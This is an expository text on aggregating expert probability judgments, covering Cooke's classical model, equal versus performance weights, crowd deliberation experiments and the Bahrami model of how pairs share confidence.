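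Cooke's comparison did not include the inverse-variance formula. For normal distributions, quantile averaging gives the average of the experts' standard deviations, while the inverse-variance formula gives a standard deviation smaller than any of theirs. It would combine ten estimates of ± 1 into one of ± 0.32. Since quantile averaging was overconfident in more than half the panels, the inverse-variance formula would probably have been overconfident in more.

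An analyst can't predict such failures. In two of the panels, the experts were about equally informative, with average scores of 1.29 and 1.25. Quantile averaging scored 0.45 for accuracy in one panel and about two in ten billion in the other, where equal weights scored 0.88. The accuracy scores differed because of where the true values fell. Neither the number of experts nor the number of test questions was strongly related to the result.

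Cooke and colleagues also looked at single best guesses, which the classical model was not built to improve. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the medians of both linear pools were close to 200.

Across 570 such predictions, averaging the medians gave a typical error 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool's median and 1.46 times that of the equally weighted pool's. Performance weights cut the typical error by only about 12% compared with equal weights. Most of the improvement over averaging medians came from asking for whole ranges and pooling the distributions.

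### Tests on questions the weights had not seen

Those comparisons are biased towards performance weights, because the same questions are used to set the weights and to test the result. Cooke and colleagues therefore also calculated weights from about 80% of each panel's questions and scored the combinations on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. A panel with ten questions has 45 such splits, each with two test questions.

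Performance weights had the higher combined score in 42 of the 49 panels. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of this would be about one in five million. The advantage came entirely from narrower distributions. Average accuracy was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, compared with 0.5 for a perfectly accurate source. The weights are also designed to raise the combined score, so a user who cares mainly about avoiding surprises has less reason to prefer them.

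The weights were unstable. A 2018 panel on ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 questions, which gave 560 ways to choose 13 questions for setting the weights. Eight experts received weight in at least one of these splits, and for seven of them the share ranged from none of the total weight to all of it. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the split tests support the method but not any particular set of weights.

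### The case that weighting adds little

Lin and Wang, in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, object to counting hits and misses because the counts are unstable. They instead compared the error each expert expected with the error the expert made. Differences between experts were smaller than the random variation between questions or from the true values themselves. They conclude that using test questions to choose experts may achieve little.

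Cooke and colleagues replied with a shuffling test. For each question, they randomly reassigned the panel's answers among its members, creating imaginary experts with no consistent ability, and they repeated this 1,000 times per panel. If experts differed only by luck, the real panels should look like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 panels, the real experts' average accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffles, whereas luck would produce two or three such panels. They estimated that the experts may be indistinguishable in about one panel in five.

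Both findings can be true. The shuffling test shows that lasting differences exist, and Lin and Wang's result concerns how large they are compared with the noise. Ten questions can reveal only large differences. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time has a 93% chance that at least eight of ten ranges will contain the answer. That chance is 5% for an expert with a true rate of 50%, so ten questions separate these two well. It is 38% for an expert with a true rate of 70%, so many such experts will look as good as the best.

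Another objection is that the evidence doesn't come from experiments. After *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* opened an exchange in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2015, Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued in the title of a rejoinder that only experiments can settle whether unequal weights are useful. The Delft panels are real applications, in which analysts chose both the experts and the test questions. Splitting the test questions avoids judging weights by the data that set them, but it doesn't show that experts who do well on test questions also do well on the questions the panel was convened to answer.

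Hemming and colleagues applied the classical model to ecologists' predictions. Fifty-eight participants in eight groups answered 13 questions by email about future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey of a reef would find. They made private estimates, discussed each other's answers, and then estimated again. Only 23 of the 58 passed the accuracy test.

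The typical group's combined distribution had an accuracy of 0.36 with equal weights and with all but one version of the performance weights. The versions that optimised the cut-off raised the informativeness score from 1.14 to at least 1.56. Quantile averaging was as informative as these, but its 90% ranges contained 77% of the true values, compared with 85% for the other methods. In some groups, the best estimates from the optimised weights were worse than those of the group's middle-ranked member. Hemming and colleagues call the improvement modest and not guaranteed, and they measured it on the same questions they used to set the weights.

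They still think test questions are useful, because the answers show whether any combination of estimates, weighted or not, deserves trust. But suitable questions take effort to find. Even for the heavily monitored Great Barrier Reef, they had trouble finding ones whose answers would arrive within three to six months.

### Confidence in a crowd of 5,180

Weights can also come from a simple confidence rating. Navajas, Niella and colleagues tested this at a public event in Buenos Aires, described in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2017). An audience of 5,180 answered eight numerical questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. Groups of five then had a minute per question to agree on answers to four of them. Afterward, everyone answered all eight again alone.

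The researchers compared the groups' agreed answers with seven formulas applied to the members' first answers. One formula weighted each answer by its confidence rating, so a rating of 10 counted twice as much as a 5. Another took the most confident member's answer. The others were the mean, the median, two averages that reduced the influence of outliers, and one that gave more weight to people who later changed their minds least. The agreed answers were significantly more accurate than the results of all seven formulas. The average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 individual first answers.

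The gain came partly from removing bias. The 2010 football World Cup had 145 goals, but the median first guess was 81. When everyone in a group errs in the same direction, no set of positive weights can correct the error, but one member with a good argument can. Answering a second time explains little of the gain, because second answers reduced the crowd's error by less than 3% on questions that nobody discussed. Navajas and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 students and asked them to rate, out of 10, how well different descriptions matched the way they had reached agreement. Sharing arguments scored 7.7, and following whoever had given the highest initial rating scored 4.9.

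This doesn't test inverse-variance weighting directly, since a rating of 8 out of 10 doesn't correspond to any standard deviation. The questions were also about general knowledge, and people had 20 seconds to answer on their own.

### Why a pair can do worse than its better member

In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) studied what people communicate when they share their confidence. Two people watched two brief displays, and each chose alone which one contained a slightly brighter target. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint decision.

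Let D be the true difference in contrast between the displays. Each person perceives D plus normal noise with standard deviation σ, and chooses a display by the sign of the result. The person's *sensitivity* is s = 1/σ, so the chance of being right depends on D × s. Bahrami and colleagues propose that a person communicates only the ratio of the perceived difference to its uncertainty, x/σ. The partner can't tell whether a high ratio comes from a strong signal or from a small uncertainty. The pair's performance then follows:

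1. Each person's ratio has an average of D × s and a standard deviation of 1.
2. The pair adds the two ratios and chooses by the sign of the sum.
3. The sum has an average of D × (s₁ + s₂). Its variance is 2, because the two noises are independent.
4. Dividing the average by the standard deviation, √2, shows that the pair performs like one person with sensitivity (s₁ + s₂)/√2.
5. If s₁ belongs to the better member, the pair does better than that member only if s₁ + s₂ > √2 × s₁. This means that s₂/s₁ must be greater than √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

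Adding x₁/σ₁ and x₂/σ₂ weights each signal by 1/σ, which is Cotes's rule, so the threshold is the same as that rule's limit, a ratio of about 2.4 between the standard deviations. If the two members could share their signals and uncertainties separately, they could weight by 1/σ², and the pair's sensitivity would be √(s₁² + s₂²), which is never below the better member's. The table gives the pair's sensitivity as a multiple of the better member's.

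| Weaker member's relative sensitivity | Sharing the ratio | Sharing signal and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 1.03 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The last row shows the weakness of 1/σ weights again, since a partner who sees nothing still makes the pair worse.

In the first experiment, 15 pairs whose members had similar sensitivities did better than their better members alone. In another, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one or both partners' displays. Pairs still gained when both displays had the same quality but not when the quality differed. Most pairs in which the less sensitive member had under 0.4 times the other's sensitivity did worse than the better member alone. The model predicts that the pair's performance relative to the better member rises linearly with this sensitivity ratio, with a slope and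 intercept of 0.71. The fitted slope was 0.60 ± 0.09 and the fitted intercept was 0.74 ± 0.05.

Two more experiments showed that the gain depends on sharing confidence. Partners who could exchange only their choices did no better than the better member alone, even though they learned the right answer after every trial. Partners who talked but never learned the right answers did outperform the better member.

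In *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (2012), Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues gave the noisy display to the same partner throughout, which made the difference between partners easier to notice. Pairs who talked still did significantly worse than their better member, even though they learned after every trial who had been right. Pairs who could not talk and only saw each other's confidence on a five-step scale did about as well as their better member. But when both partners saw equally clear displays, pairs who only talked gained more than pairs who used the scale, with or without talking. The researchers suggest that people who talk tend to treat each other's opinions as equally reliable, perhaps out of politeness or because the weaker partner wants to contribute.

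The model also assumes that people can judge their own uncertainty. *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition* describes an experiment that kept partners equally accurate, so they couldn't settle disagreements by counting each other's mistakes. How well each person's confidence tracked whether they were right still significantly affected the joint decisions.

### Choosing weights for a panel

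Self-reports are more useful for comparing one person's answers with each other than for comparing people. In the experiments with pairs, partners gained from knowing how sure each of them was on a particular trial, but they lost when they treated a weak observer's confidence as equal to a strong one's. A version of the classical model called *item weights* makes the same distinction. It takes each expert's accuracy from the test questions but measures informativeness separately for every question, so an expert who gives a wide range on an unfamiliar question loses influence only on that question. According to Cooke, anecdotal evidence suggests that item weights work better as experts get more training in stating probabilities.

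An analyst can also use an expert's track record to correct the stated ranges. If the expert's errors on test questions are typically 2.4 times the stated standard deviation, the analyst can multiply the expert's other uncertainties by 2.4 before applying the inverse-variance formula. With ten questions and normal errors, the estimated variance is typically off by about 45%. That error is tolerable when one expert's hit rate is 90% and another's is 50%, since the uncorrected weights would be wrong by a factor of six. When the experts are about equally overconfident, the correction adds more error than it removes, much as estimated weights do in the forecast combination puzzle.

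When experts have no track record, the evidence favours averaging their whole distributions with equal weights over averaging their percentiles. In the 49 panels, the equally weighted distributions were less informative than the performance-weighted ones, with ranges about twice as wide by Cooke and colleagues' rough guide.
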